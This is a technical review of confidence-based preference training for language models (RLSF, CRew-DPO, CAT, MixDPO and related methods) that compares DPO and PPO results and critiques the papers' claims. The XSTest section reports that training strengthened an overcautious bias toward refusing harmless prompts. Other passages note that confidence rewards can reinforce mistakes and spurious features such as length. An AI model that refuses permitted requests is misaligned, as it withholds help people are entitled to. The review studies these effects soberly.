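Accuracy on the first 100 GSM8K questions depended heavily on the confidence measure used to pick a branch. Picking the branch with the highest disparity gave 72% accuracy, compared with 44% for the greedy response. Picking the branch with the highest log-probability gave 37%, or 51% after normalizing for length. The branch with the highest disparity contained written reasoning 88% of the time.

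Much of this advantage comes from separating responses that reason from responses that don't. When Wang and Zhou prompted PaLM-2 to reason step by step, its greedy accuracy on GSM8K was already 75.1%. Picking the highest-disparity branch raised it to 78.6%, while an ordinary vote among ten samples gave 85.3%. On Mistral-7B with the same prompt, disparity gave 40.2% and voting 39.4%. Two of the three models that van Niekerk and colleagues trained had already learned to follow instructions (Gemma 2) or to reason at length (a version of Qwen 2.5), so there was probably less contrast between branches that reasoned and branches that didn't, which is what disparity detects best.

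Because of the branching, the two responses in a pair always differ in their first token. If responses that start with "We" tend to be worked solutions and those that start with "60" tend to be bare answers, the policy can easily lower its loss by starting with "We" more often. That could improve accuracy considerably without improving the model's arithmetic.

### The same ranking under DPO and PPO

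Van Niekerk and colleagues ran DPO directly on the ranked pairs. For PPO, they first trained a reward model on the pairs, starting from a copy of the same language model. They tested on two sets of arithmetic word problems (MultiArith and GSM8K) and two sets of multiple-choice questions (CommonsenseQA and ARC Easy, which covers elementary science). "Qwen" is a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and Phi-2 is a small Microsoft model.

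The table gives accuracy and then ECE, both in percent. "Top branch" means taking the untrained model's highest-disparity response out of ten.

| Model and test set | Before training | Top branch | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MultiArith | 79.44 / 20.75 | 77.77 / 22.22 | 71.62 / 25.12 | 78.06 / 18.35 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | 53.67 / 42.86 | 58.52 / 41.46 | 50.73 / 38.15 | 58.62 / 41.92 |
| Gemma 2, MultiArith | 98.12 / 7.43 | 99.01 / 4.12 | 96.13 / 10.52 | 98.83 / 7.81 |
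| Gemma 2, GSM8K | 85.57 / 12.24 | 89.18 / 10.94 | 84.74 / 17.43 | 88.14 / 12.54 |
| Gemma 2, ARC Easy | 96.96 / 16.12 | 96.28 / 3.03 | 97.05 / 18.83 | 97.04 / 5.12 |
| Phi-2, CommonsenseQA | 54.46 / 25.12 | 58.91 / 23.11 | 59.79 / 30.91 | 61.13 / 19.64 |

DPO worsened ECE in five of the six comparisons, while PPO improved it in four and worsened it by less than half a point in the other two. DPO also lowered accuracy in all four arithmetic comparisons, by almost 8 points for Qwen on MultiArith. On CommonsenseQA, DPO raised Phi-2's accuracy by 5.3 points but worsened its calibration by 5.8 points.

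PPO's results are good, but not as consistent as in the paper's summary. Van Niekerk and colleagues list better calibration on every task, without harm to accuracy, among their contributions, but their results include the two small ECE increases for Gemma 2 and a 1.4-point drop in Qwen's accuracy on MultiArith.

The "top branch" column serves the same purpose here as the majority vote did for vote pairs. If PPO only moved probability towards the responses that disparity already favoured, a single response should become about as accurate as the old model's top branch. PPO's accuracy was within about a point of the top branch's in five of the six comparisons, and exceeded it by 2.2 points in the other, with Phi-2. PPO is useful even where it adds nothing to what the old model could do with ten tries, because the trained model needs only one response per question.

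The models are small and the tests are easy. Gemma 2 had almost no room to improve on MultiArith or ARC Easy. Each optimizer ran with one main configuration, and the results have no error bars. The size of the Gemma 2 model is also unclear, because the paper lists the 2-billion-parameter version, but the caption above the same ARC Easy starting score refers to the 9-billion-parameter version.

Qwen's GSM8K score is also oddly low for a reasoning model. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 71.3% before training. Perhaps Qwen's long reasoning often ended without an answer that the grading program could read. If so, some of PPO's 5-point gain may come from Qwen learning to finish its answers properly.

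### Too sure or not sure enough

Before training, Gemma 2's ECE on ARC Easy came mostly from underconfidence, meaning the model was right more often than its probabilities implied. ECE counts overconfidence and underconfidence alike, but the model answered only 3.04% of the questions wrongly. Because confidence can't exceed 100%, overconfidence can account for at most 3.04 of the 16.12 points, which leaves at least 13.08 points of underconfidence.

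PPO fixed this by making the model more confident. Average confidence equals accuracy plus the overconfident part of the ECE minus the underconfident part, which puts it at 87% or less before training and 92% or more afterwards. Sharpening would have the same effect on a test where the model's top answer is nearly always right, so the largest calibration gain in the table is not evidence that the model learned to assign lower confidence to its wrong answers. A discrimination measure such as AUROC could test that, but the paper reports only accuracy and ECE for the trained policies.

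Qwen seems to have the opposite problem. Before training, its ECE on MultiArith was 20.75 and its error rate was 20.56%. The top branch had an ECE of 22.22 and an error rate of 22.23%. ECE and error rate coincide when a model is almost certain of every answer, right or wrong. That would also affect the labels, because if nearly every branch has a disparity close to 1, differences in the second or third decimal place decide which response is chosen.

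In one published CommonsenseQA example, training made a model less sure of a wrong answer. The question asks what a person gains by thinking hard about a new subject. Before training, the model answered "fatigue" with a probability of 0.993 and gave the correct answer, "knowledge", a probability of 0.004. After training, it still answered "fatigue", but with a probability of 0.712, and the probability of "knowledge" rose to 0.138. Simple sharpening would have made "fatigue" even more likely, so PPO may be doing something more on some questions. Van Niekerk and colleagues chose the example to illustrate better calibration, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

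### Why the optimizers might part

Van Niekerk and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning is particularly well suited to confidence rewards. However, their experiments compare two complete training procedures that differ in several ways, so the explanations below are hypotheses.

The reward model scores every response with one set of parameters, so a few wrong labels may have little influence if most similar pairs point the other way. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) gives a theoretical version of this advantage. Suppose responses have $d$ features and only $k$ of them determine which response is better. With $n$ pairs, DPO's estimation error is at least of order $d/n$, while a reward model that exploits the sparsity can bring it down to order $k \log d / n$. With 1,000 features of which 10 matter, and ignoring constants, these are $1{,}000/n$ and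 about $69/n$. The same analysis finds that DPO can do better when the reward model cannot represent the true reward, and nobody knows which case describes confidence labels.

PPO also trains on fresh responses, while DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) suggests that using a fixed set may limit exploration. The difference could matter more than usual in RLSF, because some of the fixed responses start with the policy's ninth or tenth most likely first token. DPO therefore trains partly on openings that the model would seldom write, while PPO samples from the policy at a temperature of 0.7 and trains more on typical responses.

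A third possibility is that DPO overfits its fixed pairs. Van Niekerk and colleagues trained for five epochs, and their label smoothing of 0.01 only weakly limits the margins. By the earlier formula, the best margin for an isolated pair is $\log(0.99/0.01)$, or 4.6. With $\beta = 0.2$, the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one could still grow by a factor of about ten billion. PPO's settings allow an even larger change. With rewards between −1 and 1 and a KL coefficient of 0.05, the odds at the RLHF optimum can grow by a factor of $e^{40}$, or more than $10^{17}$. If overfitting explains the gap, the cause is therefore how far each run actually moved the model, not the strength of the penalty. Both optimizers used a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$, which may have suited PPO better.

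The squeezing effect, which moves probability towards the model's most likely response, could be part of such overfitting. This effect should make a model overconfident, but Gemma 2 was mostly underconfident on ARC Easy after DPO too. By the same arithmetic as before, underconfidence accounts for at least 15.9 of the 18.8 points of ECE. Likelihood displacement fits this result better, because it can lower the probability of the chosen answer.

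The paper separately tests one difference between PPO and DPO, which is that PPO discounted its reward by a factor of 0.98 per token. A reward of 1 at the end of a response is worth 0.13 at the start if the response is 100 tokens long, and 0.02 if it is 200. This favours shorter responses when rewards are positive, and DPO has no such term. Without the discount, PPO on Gemma 2 scored 98.52% on MultiArith and 87.13% on GSM8K, at most about a point lower than with it and still well ahead of DPO. Its ECE also stayed well below DPO's on both. Discounting therefore explains only a small part of the gap between PPO and DPO.

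PPO doesn't protect accuracy or calibration by itself. Van Niekerk and colleagues also ran PPO with URM, an outside reward model trained on labelled preferences. In all four arithmetic comparisons, accuracy was lower and ECE higher than in the starting model. For Gemma 2 on GSM8K, accuracy fell from 85.57% to 82.43% and ECE rose from 12.24 to 17.83, about the same ECE as DPO on confidence pairs. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) likewise found that both DPO and reinforcement learning degraded calibration, even with correct labels. The good results in the table must therefore depend on combining PPO with the confidence-based reward.

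### What 76 and 81 percent agreement measures

Van Niekerk and colleagues tested their reward models on the mathematics part of RewardBench, a public test of whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. The model built from Qwen's confidence matched the benchmark's label on 76.13% of pairs, and the one built from Gemma 2's matched it on 81.43%. Guessing would give 50%, and URM scored 97.00%. The two confidence-based models' scores are respectable given that they were trained without human preferences or correct answers.

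The benchmark's pairs differ from RLSF's, so its results don't imply that 19 to 24% of the confidence pairs had wrong labels. For *RewardBench*, Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) took 447 questions from the MATH dataset and paired each reference solution with a wrong answer from a fine-tuned GPT-4. They kept only questions on which GPT-4 had made an error, so each pair has exactly one correct response. RLSF's pairs come from a single model, and both answers may be right or both wrong.

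Pairs of two right answers could be common. As a rough estimate, if each of Gemma 2's branches on GSM8K were independently correct 85.57% of the time, both responses would be correct in 73% of random pairs, both wrong in 2%, and only one correct in 25%. On MultiArith, both would be correct in 96%. The true shares of pairs with two right answers could be lower, because branches from unlikely first tokens are probably less accurate, or higher, because branches of one model tend to succeed or fail together. On an easy test, then, most labels may show only which of two right answers the model was more confident in, and the optimizer can learn whatever else distinguishes those responses.

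The benchmark also has a flaw. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) found in *reWordBench* that the correct solution in every mathematics pair puts its final answer in a LaTeX box, while the wrong one puts it under an "# Answer" heading. When they swapped the two formats, accuracy could fall from above 95% to 73%. A reward model that had only learned to score boxed answers higher would do well on the original pairs. This problem applies equally to URM's 97% and the RLSF scores.

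Finally, the test measures the reward model rather than the labels it was trained on, and the model may correct some label errors and add others. The wrong labels would be easy to count on GSM8K, where the answers are known, but the paper doesn't report a count. High agreement with RewardBench also did not guarantee useful training. URM agreed with the benchmark far more often than the RLSF reward models did, yet PPO with URM made both policies worse at arithmetic.

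### Shorter explanations and more caution

The reward models also learned features of the text that disparity does not directly measure. Van Niekerk and colleagues print five of the trained Gemma 2's responses, with each word coloured by the reward model's score for the text up to that point. A verbose explanation scored lower than concise ones, and they interpret this as a learned preference for efficiency. A correct answer without reasoning received a positive but not very high score. In another example, Gemma 2 justified its answer after the fact with irrelevant explanations.

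Disparity is measured only on the answer tokens, so a preference for concise text can arise only if the model's concise responses also tended to have more confident answers. Length could therefore be a spurious feature, even though the confidence measure has no length term. Five examples are too few to establish the pattern. The word-by-word scores are also questionable, because the reward model was trained only on complete responses and is scoring unfinished ones here.

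A test on safety prompts shows more clearly that confidence pairs can strengthen a habit unrelated to correct answers. XSTest mixes dangerous requests with harmless ones that contain alarming words, such as how to "kill" a computer process. GPT-4o compared responses from trained Gemma 2 models with those from the original model. It preferred the model trained on arithmetic 50.73% of the time and the one trained on CommonsenseQA 51.82% of the time, so training on reasoning tasks hardly changed behaviour on these prompts. It preferred the model trained on XSTest prompts 63.24% of the time.

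Van Niekerk and colleagues first present this result as a safety improvement, because RLSF reinforced the original model's caution. In their limitations section, they describe it as a stronger overcautious bias. The second reading is a serious concern because XSTest tests for needless refusals. According to Lambert and colleagues, 250 of its prompts should be answered. A single preference rate doesn't separate better refusals of dangerous requests from new refusals of harmless ones.

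They warn that RLSF could likewise amplify a model's existing harmful biases, and that it encourages reasoning without guaranteeing it. The model must already have some competence from earlier training. Two later surveys extend the warning to ordinary mistakes. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026), which discusses RLSF, notes that miscalibrated confidence can reinforce errors. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) adds that a confidence reward can track correctness less and less as a model is optimized for it.

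The "fatigue" question is an example of how the labels could do this. Suppose one branch answers "fatigue" with a disparity of 0.99 and another answers "knowledge" with a disparity of 0.60. RLSF marks "fatigue" as chosen, and the large gap between the scores makes the wrong label look especially trustworthy.

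## Pairs with known correct answers, selected by confidence

A builder with an answer key would never mark a confident "fatigue" as chosen over the correct answer, "knowledge". The key determines which answer is preferred, so the builder can use confidence to decide which pairs enter the training set and how much each one counts. When confidence alone supplies the label, it sets both which answer is preferred and the size of the gap. Two methods that use an answer key select very different pairs.

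### The widest gaps between right and wrong

CRew-DPO, the training method in *Confidence as a Reward*, measures confidence as the average probability of the final answer's tokens. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct writes 30 solutions to each training problem, and the method uses the answer key to sort them into correct and incorrect. It then pairs every correct solution with every incorrect one, always with the correct one as the chosen response. A problem with at least one correct and one incorrect solution yields between 29 and 225 pairs. From these, the method keeps the ten with the largest difference in confidence (fifteen on GSM8K) and runs ordinary DPO on them.

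The paper gives no formula for this difference and doesn't state whether it is signed or absolute. It is probably the correct solution's confidence minus the incorrect one's, since the stated aim is for correct solutions to have higher confidence. The rule would then favour pairs that confidence already ranks correctly and put confident mistakes last. The same aim could also justify an absolute difference, because confidence most needs to change on confident mistakes.

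The researchers tested both problem solving and judging. Their judging test, RewardMATH, gives one correct and nine incorrect solutions to each problem. The solution whose final answer the model assigns the highest probability counts as its pick, so guessing would score 10%. Each pair of columns in the table shows results for one training set, in percentages.

| Training | MATH: solving | MATH: judging | GSM8K: solving | GSM8K: judging |
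|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2 | 27.12 | 90.37 | 27.12 |
| DPO on random correct-incorrect pairs | 73.0 | 29.19 | 92.27 | 27.33 |
| Imitating correct solutions, round 1 | 74.8 | 28.78 | 92.42 | 26.09 |
| CRew-DPO, round 1 | 75.0 | 36.02 | 92.42 | 30.43 |
| CRew-DPO, round 2 | 71.4 | 38.72 | 92.57 | 29.81 |

Training on MATH improved judging far more than solving. CRew-DPO solved only ten more of the 500 problems than training on random pairs did, and each score has a sampling error of about two percentage points. Imitating correct solutions, which uses no rejected responses, did almost as well. A majority vote among 16 samples from the untrained model scored 78.2%, higher than any of the trained models. In the second round on MATH, solving fell almost to its starting level, while judging rose to the level of the untrained 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 (38.51%).

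The judging test uses the same answer-token probability that selected the pairs, so training may have improved that number more than it improved the model's mathematics. But the improvement also appeared when the researchers used the trained model's confidence to weight votes among the untrained model's solutions. This worked better than weighting them by the untrained model's confidence, even when the training problems came from GSM8K and the votes were on MATH.

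The random-pair baseline is the closest to an ablation, but it appears to use one pair per problem while CRew-DPO uses ten or fifteen, so the number of pairs could explain part of the difference. Ten random pairs per problem would have been a fairer comparison.

### Right against right, wrong against wrong

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CAT* (Confidence-Adaptive Thinking), instead use confidence to shorten the output of reasoning models without losing accuracy. Each pair contains either two correct responses or two incorrect ones, according to the answer key. CAT chooses the shorter response if both are correct. If both are incorrect, it chooses the longer one, to discourage the model from giving up early.

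Confidence enters through a score for each pair. Let $r(y)$ be $1/|y|$ for a correct response of $|y|$ tokens and $-1/|y|$ for an incorrect one. $SC$ is self-certainty, which measures how far the model's next-token distributions lie from uniform. With $\Delta$ for the chosen response's value minus the rejected one's, the score is

$$s = \begin{cases} \Delta r \cdot \Delta SC & \text{if both are correct} \\ \Delta r \cdot (-\Delta SC) & \text{if both are incorrect} \end{cases}$$

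$\Delta r$ is positive in both cases. For two correct responses, the score is highest when the shorter one is also much more certain. The minus sign reverses this for two incorrect responses, so the score is highest when the rejected response is short and confident. A negative score lowers a pair's rank but never swaps its labels. The builder discards the lowest-scoring 15% of candidates across all problems, then keeps at most one high-scoring pair of each kind per problem.

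### Four solutions under both rules

Suppose a model writes four solutions to one problem. The two methods use different confidence measures, so the table gives both.

| Solution | Correct? | Answer-token confidence | Self-certainty | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.95 | 18 | 500 |
| B | yes | 0.55 | 16 | 1,000 |
| C | no | 0.90 | 17 | 400 |
| D | no | 0.30 | 15 | 800 |

CRew-DPO has four candidate pairs, with signed confidence differences of 0.65 for A over D, 0.25 for B over D, 0.05 for A over C and −0.35 for B over C. If the builder keeps two pairs, ranking by signed difference selects A over D and B over D, which leaves out solution C, the confident mistake. Ranking by absolute difference would select A over D and B over C.

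CAT's candidates are A over B and D over C. For A over B, $\Delta r$ is 1/500 − 1/1,000, or 0.001, and the certainty gap is 2, so the score is 0.002. For D over C, $\Delta r$ is 1/400 − 1/800, or 0.00125. The certainty gap is −2, which the minus sign changes to 2, so the score is 0.0025. CAT rejects the confident mistake, C, but prefers D, which is also wrong. If C had been less certain than D, the score would have been negative and CAT would probably have dropped the pair.

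The training loss also uses confidence. It is a version of SimPO, a relative of DPO that compares average log-probabilities per token and has no reference model. Jiang and colleagues weight each response's term according to its self-certainty divided by the square root of its length. For a rejected wrong answer, the weight is $\sigma(SC/\sqrt{|y|})$, which is 0.70 for solution C. If C's self-certainty were 15 instead of 17, the weight would be 0.68. The loss therefore adds only a small extra penalty for a confident mistake, and the reversed sign mainly affects which pairs are selected.

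Few of the surviving pairs contain incorrect responses. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, the final set had 1,765 pairs of correct responses and 130 pairs of incorrect ones. For Qwen3-8B, only 40 of 1,557 pairs consisted of incorrect responses. Some of the incorrect responses may simply be unfinished. The builder cut off samples at 4,096 tokens, and the 7B model's answers to similar problems averaged 3,657 tokens when the limit was 32,768. A response cut off before its answer would presumably count as wrong, and it would tend to become the chosen response in its pair because of its length.

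### With and without the confidence terms

Jiang and colleagues trained three models and tested each on MATH-500, the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME (an American mathematics competition) and the GPQA science questions. Accuracy rose by 0.4 to 5.6 points in all nine combinations of model and test, while responses became 4% to 36% shorter.

Much of that improvement doesn't require confidence. In *DAST*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had already used the same two kinds of pairs, ranking responses by correctness and by length relative to a budget. The budget is larger for problems the model solves less often. In Jiang and colleagues' comparison on the 7B model, DAST achieved 82% of CAT's accuracy gain on MATH-500, 61% on AIME and 58% on GPQA. Shen and colleagues also tried correct-over-incorrect pairs, the only kind CRew-DPO uses, and report that these pairs didn't improve performance.

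Unlike CRew-DPO, CAT has a direct test of what confidence adds. Jiang and colleagues removed self-certainty from pair selection alone, from the loss alone, and from both. The table gives the 7B model's accuracy in percent, then its average response length in tokens.

| Where confidence is used | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 91.7 / 3,657 | 53.3 / 12,831 | 49.2 / 8,553 |
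| Nowhere | 92.6 / 2,511 | 50.0 / 10,507 | 49.5 / 7,561 |
| Pair selection only | 93.2 / 2,771 | 53.3 / 9,088 | 51.0 / 8,036 |
| Loss only | 93.0 / 2,512 | 56.7 / 9,131 | 50.5 / 7,745 |
| Both | 93.9 / 2,431 | 58.9 / 9,880 | 54.0 / 7,781 |

Adding confidence to either part raised accuracy on every benchmark, whether or not the other part already used it. This consistency is some evidence that confidence adds information beyond correctness and length. However, the gains are small, and the scores are averages of three runs without error bars. The largest difference, on AIME, is 53 correct answers against 45, out of 90 across the three runs. Adding confidence to pair selection alone gained three answers on AIME. Jiang and colleagues also tuned two of the method's settings on MATH-500, which may inflate the full version's score there.

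Another weakness in the test of the loss is that the paper doesn't specify what replaces self-certainty in the ratio. If the researchers left it out, the ratio for solution C would fall from 0.85 to 0.05, and the balance between the chosen and rejected terms would shift in every pair. Replacing self-certainty with its average value would have removed the differences in confidence without this side effect.

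No experiment isolates the effect of the reversed sign. That would require a run that uses the ordinary sign for incorrect pairs, or one that leaves those pairs out. Because only 130 of the 1,895 pairs are incorrect, either run might show no measurable change.

### What confidence adds to an answer key

When the correct answer is known, a builder could use confidence to select pairs in opposite ways. One is to prefer pairs where the model is much more confident in the correct answer than in the wrong one, as CRew-DPO does, because a correct answer given with little confidence may be a lucky guess. The other is to prefer pairs where the rejected answer is a confident mistake, because those mistakes are the most important to correct.

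Most of the related evidence favours training on harder cases, including an experiment in *Confidence as a Reward* itself. Llama-3 8B Base learned more from imitating the correct solutions with the lowest confidence than from imitating those with the highest, and this held for all three models used to compute confidence. The signed rule tends to pick the most confident correct solutions instead. Imitation by a different model may not predict what DPO does, but the paper doesn't discuss the conflict between this result and the signed rule.

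Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, trained a separate model to write wrong solutions that look right. They used these as the rejected responses in DPO and the policy's own correct solutions as the chosen ones. On all three models they tested, this gave a higher average score than rejecting the policy's ordinary mistakes. A reward model and a judge model measured plausibility, so the result concerns mistakes that are hard to spot, which aren't necessarily the ones the policy is confident in. The rejected solutions also came from another model, which may have affected the scores.

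Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfident Errors Need Stronger Correction*, tested the idea more directly, though with reinforcement learning instead of pairs. They increased the penalty for a wrong answer according to how much more probable it had become since training began. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's chance of solving a problem in one try went from 73.4% to 74.2%, which is within the margin of error. Its chance of solving it at least once in 32 tries rose from 91.3% to 94.3%. Their formula raises the penalty for every wrong answer to some extent, so harsher penalties in general could explain part of the gain. A variant that raised the penalty only for wrong answers that had become more probable kept 1.8 points of the 3-point gain. *ICPO* (2025) similarly gives extra credit to improbable correct answers and a larger penalty to highly probable wrong ones.

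Which response is labeled as preferred may matter less than one would expect. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) trained Nemotron-8B with DPO on mathematics responses from the smaller Nemotron-4B. Accuracy was 57.26% with correct responses chosen over incorrect ones and 56.63% with the labels reversed. Pairs of two correct or two incorrect responses fell in between, and all four sets improved mathematics accuracy over the model before DPO. (The paper's text conflicts with these results, describing pairs of two incorrect responses as the worst and giving a spread of 1.1 points.) If reversed labels can raise accuracy, a gain over the model before DPO shows little about how much the answer key or the confidence score contributed.

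Using known correct answers doesn't protect calibration either. In *Know When You're Wrong*, DPO made calibration worse, while supervised training on the same answers produced well-calibrated confidence. The DPO run was crude, though, because the rejected response on GSM8K was an empty string. *Forward versus Backward* (2026) used real incorrect solutions and found a related problem. Before training, the model flagged 67.8% of its own errors when asked to check its work. After DPO on correct-incorrect pairs, it flagged only 44.7%, although its accuracy had improved. CRew-DPO's judging score can't rule out the same effect, because it depends only on how confidence ranks ten solutions, and neither CRew-DPO nor CAT reports calibration error after training.

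## How large the gap between the two responses should be

CRew-DPO keeps the pairs with the widest confidence gap, but its experiments never vary the width. Other researchers have varied the gap between responses, measuring it by a reward model's score, a judge's rating, a small annotator model's confidence, or the model's own probabilities. A result for one of these measures may not hold for another. None of the experiments below uses the policy's own confidence to decide which response to mark as chosen. Most of them measure how highly a judge or reward model scores the answers, which isn't the same as how often the answers are correct.

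### The best sample against the worst

A common recipe samples five responses to each prompt, scores them with a reward model, and pairs the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. Drawing more samples raises the highest score and lowers the lowest, which widens the gap between them. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, tested whether this helps. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on pairs scored by ArmoRM and evaluated it on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge compares a model's answers to 805 questions with GPT-4-Turbo's. The length-controlled win rate, which corrects for judges' preference for long answers, was 23.8% before training. It reached 45.2% with 5 samples per prompt and 46.9% with 20, then fell to 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400. The training loss fell as the number of samples grew.

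To find better pairs, they modeled the scores of each prompt's responses as a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then picked the responses whose scores were closest to set points on it. The table gives length-controlled win rates with 400 samples per prompt.

| Rejected response | Chosen: best sample | Chosen: μ + 2σ |
|---|---|---|
| Worst sample | 42.0% | 39.4% |
| μ − 2σ | 49.1% | 50.7% |
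| μ − σ | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| μ | 48.2% | 46.8% |
| μ + σ | 42.3% | 35.2% |
| μ + 2σ | 28.4% | – |

Very narrow gaps clearly work badly. At the wide end, the harm seems to come from using the worst sample as the rejected response rather than from the width of the gap. On a normal curve, the best and worst of 400 samples lie about 3σ from the mean. Choosing the best sample and rejecting one at μ − 2σ gives a gap of about 5σ, as does choosing one at μ + 2σ and rejecting the worst, yet the win rates are 49.1% and 39.4%. Between the extremes, the choice matters little. When the best sample is chosen, rejecting an average response instead of one at μ − 2σ lowers the win rate by less than a point, which is smaller than the sampling error of about 1.8 points for a win rate near 50% on 805 questions.

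The pattern was similar with 200 samples and three other models. Xiao and colleagues recommend μ − 2σ for the rejected response. When there are too few samples to estimate the curve, they use the worst of five random samples as the rejected response and the best of all the samples as the chosen one. They call this a proxy for μ − 2σ, although the lowest of five draws from a normal curve is on average only about 1.2σ below the mean. Judging by the table, this difference should hardly matter. The improvement itself may be small. They report 49.1%, compared with 45.2% for their own five-sample run, but an earlier group had published 48.2% for the same recipe and model.

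The paper's explanation is that an extreme score gap saturates the DPO loss, leaving little to learn from. This doesn't follow, because the loss is computed from the policy's implicit rewards, not ArmoRM's scores, so a pair with a huge score gap starts at the same loss of 0.69 as any other. A likelier reason is that the worst of 400 samples is often defective, such as a reply that breaks off or repeats itself. The policy can quickly learn to avoid such replies, which would explain the low training loss, but it would seldom have written one anyway. The paper doesn't describe the rejected texts, so this is a guess.

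The same caution might apply to rejecting the least confident of many samples, but nobody has run that experiment with confidence in place of ArmoRM's score. Chat scores improved, but arithmetic did not improve much. Accuracy on GSM8K was 75.1% before training and between 75.2% and 77.3% after it, with no steady trend as the number of samples grew.

### Pairs that resist training

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, rank pairs by how hard they are to learn, without an outside score. They split the data in half, train a model with DPO on each half, and record each model's loss on the other half. After three such splits, every pair has three losses from models that never trained on it, and their average is its difficulty. The DPO loss depends only on the reward margin, so a pair is difficult when models trained on other pairs give it a small or negative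 margin. A pair can have a wide gap in judge ratings and still be difficult.

Training on the easiest half of UltraFeedback, a set of about 61,000 pairs rated by GPT-4, worked much better than training on all of it. For Mistral-7B, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 27.1% with the easiest half and 15.1% with the full set. For Llama-3-8B, it was 24.9% and 18.2%.

Gao and colleagues conclude that the difficult pairs exceed the model's capacity. On a smaller dataset, the best share of pairs to train on rose with model size, from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to 81% for a 14-billion one. They argue that label noise isn't the main cause, because flipping the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs didn't help. That test can only rule out that most of the labels are wrong. If 40 of every 100 hard labels are wrong, flipping all 100 leaves 60 wrong. Flipping only the labels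 that disagreed with a reward model's ranking was a better test, and it raised win rates by less than a point. They still describe the very hardest pairs as likely mislabelled. In one, the prompt is a request to add punctuation, but the chosen response contains a travel essay, while the rejected one just adds the punctuation.

The printed examples also suggest that difficulty may partly measure whether a pair follows the dataset's usual style. In all three of the easiest pairs, the rejected response is in the voice of an excited toddler and the chosen one is plain. In one of the three hardest, a gushing reply is chosen over a plain "Yes". A model that had learned only to avoid gushing would find the first three easy and the last one hard. Six examples are too few to show how common this is.

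On the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, all four models scored lower after training on the easy half of the pairs than after training on all of them. Mistral had the largest drop, scoring 14.5% with the easy half and 30.4% with all the pairs. It had scored 40.7% before any preference training. Gao and colleagues give two reasons: mathematics problems are often among the difficult pairs, and Mistral often gave correct answers in a conversational form that the grading program didn't accept. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised Mistral's score to 28.6%.

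### Near-ties under two losses

Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, propose keeping the unclear pairs but training on them differently. They define the gap as the difference between a language model's ratings of the two responses. To see how the gap affects DPO, they divided UltraFeedback into three groups by gap size and trained Llama-3-8B on 5,000 pairs from each. Training on pairs with wider gaps produced higher win rates and made the loss fall faster.

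Their method, MixDPO, therefore uses DPO only where the gap is at least 0.5, starting with the widest gaps. On the remaining 7,387 pairs it switches to supervised training, which raises the probability of the chosen response and ignores the rejected one. If two responses are rated 8.0 and 7.8 but the lower-rated one is better, DPO would push the model away from the better response. Supervised training would only make the model imitate a response that is nearly as good, so the wrong label would do little harm.

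The table gives win rates for Llama-3-8B. Arena-Hard is another chat test judged by a model. "Easiest half" refers to Pang and colleagues' re-run of Gao's method.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 3.7% | 10.2% | 3.9% |
| DPO on all pairs | 9.4% | 16.8% | 20.4% |
| Easiest half | 8.9% | 30.4% | 20.5% |
| MixDPO | 14.4% | 36.7% | 16.6% |

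The paper describes MixDPO as consistently better than its rivals, but MixDPO did worse than plain DPO on Arena-Hard. The re-run of Gao's method also gave less favourable results than the original. In the re-run, the method nearly doubled the raw win rate compared with plain DPO, but the advantage disappeared after the correction for length, which suggests that much of it came from longer answers. Gao and colleagues list a tendency towards longer responses as a limitation. The two papers used different judges, so their win rates aren't directly comparable.

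To test what the near-ties contribute, Pang and colleagues ran the same DPO stage and then either continued DPO on the near-ties, stopped training, or switched to supervised training on them. Supervised training gave the best length-controlled win rate, but the benefit is fragile. When they raised the threshold from 0.5 to 1, so that 18,653 pairs got supervised training, the win rate fell to 6.5%, below plain DPO. At 1.5 it was 3.8%, about where the model started. In another run, they swapped the near-ties with the next-narrowest tenth of the data, so that the near-ties got DPO and the other tenth got supervised training. This gave 8.7%. The paper presents that run as a sign of robustness to errors in the ratings, but the whole length-controlled gain was lost, leaving the result slightly below both plain DPO and the re-run of Gao's method.

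They attribute the harm under DPO to likelihood displacement between similar responses, but their other results give this little support. Pairs with narrow rating gaps tended to be further apart in meaning according to an embedding model, which they blame on the embedding model. Removing the pairs with the highest CHES scores, which Razin and colleagues designed to predict displacement, didn't improve on plain DPO. The two responses in a near-tie can be quite different texts of similar quality, and then the simplest explanation for the harm is that the label is close to random.

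The quality of the two responses seems to matter less than the gap between them. In a separate test on 2,000 pairs with tied ratings, pairs of two good responses gave Llama a length-controlled win rate of 2.7%, and pairs of two poor ones gave it 2.9%. For Mistral, the figures were 4.2% and 3.3%. In Xiao's experiments, too, when the rejected response was at μ − 2σ, choosing a response at μ + 2σ did at least as well as choosing the best sample.

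### A small annotator's confidence

Afzali and colleagues measure the gap as a judge's confidence, from 0 to 1, and multiply each pair's loss by it. In the main experiments, the judge is a small annotator model that learns from 30% of the human labels and then labels the other 70% of the pairs for a larger model. They measure how often a reward model scores the trained model's reply above the one it gave before preference training. The table shows these percentages for this method and for DPO on all the human labels.

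| Data | OPT-1.3B, all human labels | OPT-1.3B, weighted | Qwen2.5-7B, all human labels | Qwen2.5-7B, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 69.2 | 72.9 | 65.7 | 72.0 |
| Helpfulness | 70.2 | 72.7 | 58.5 | 70.8 |
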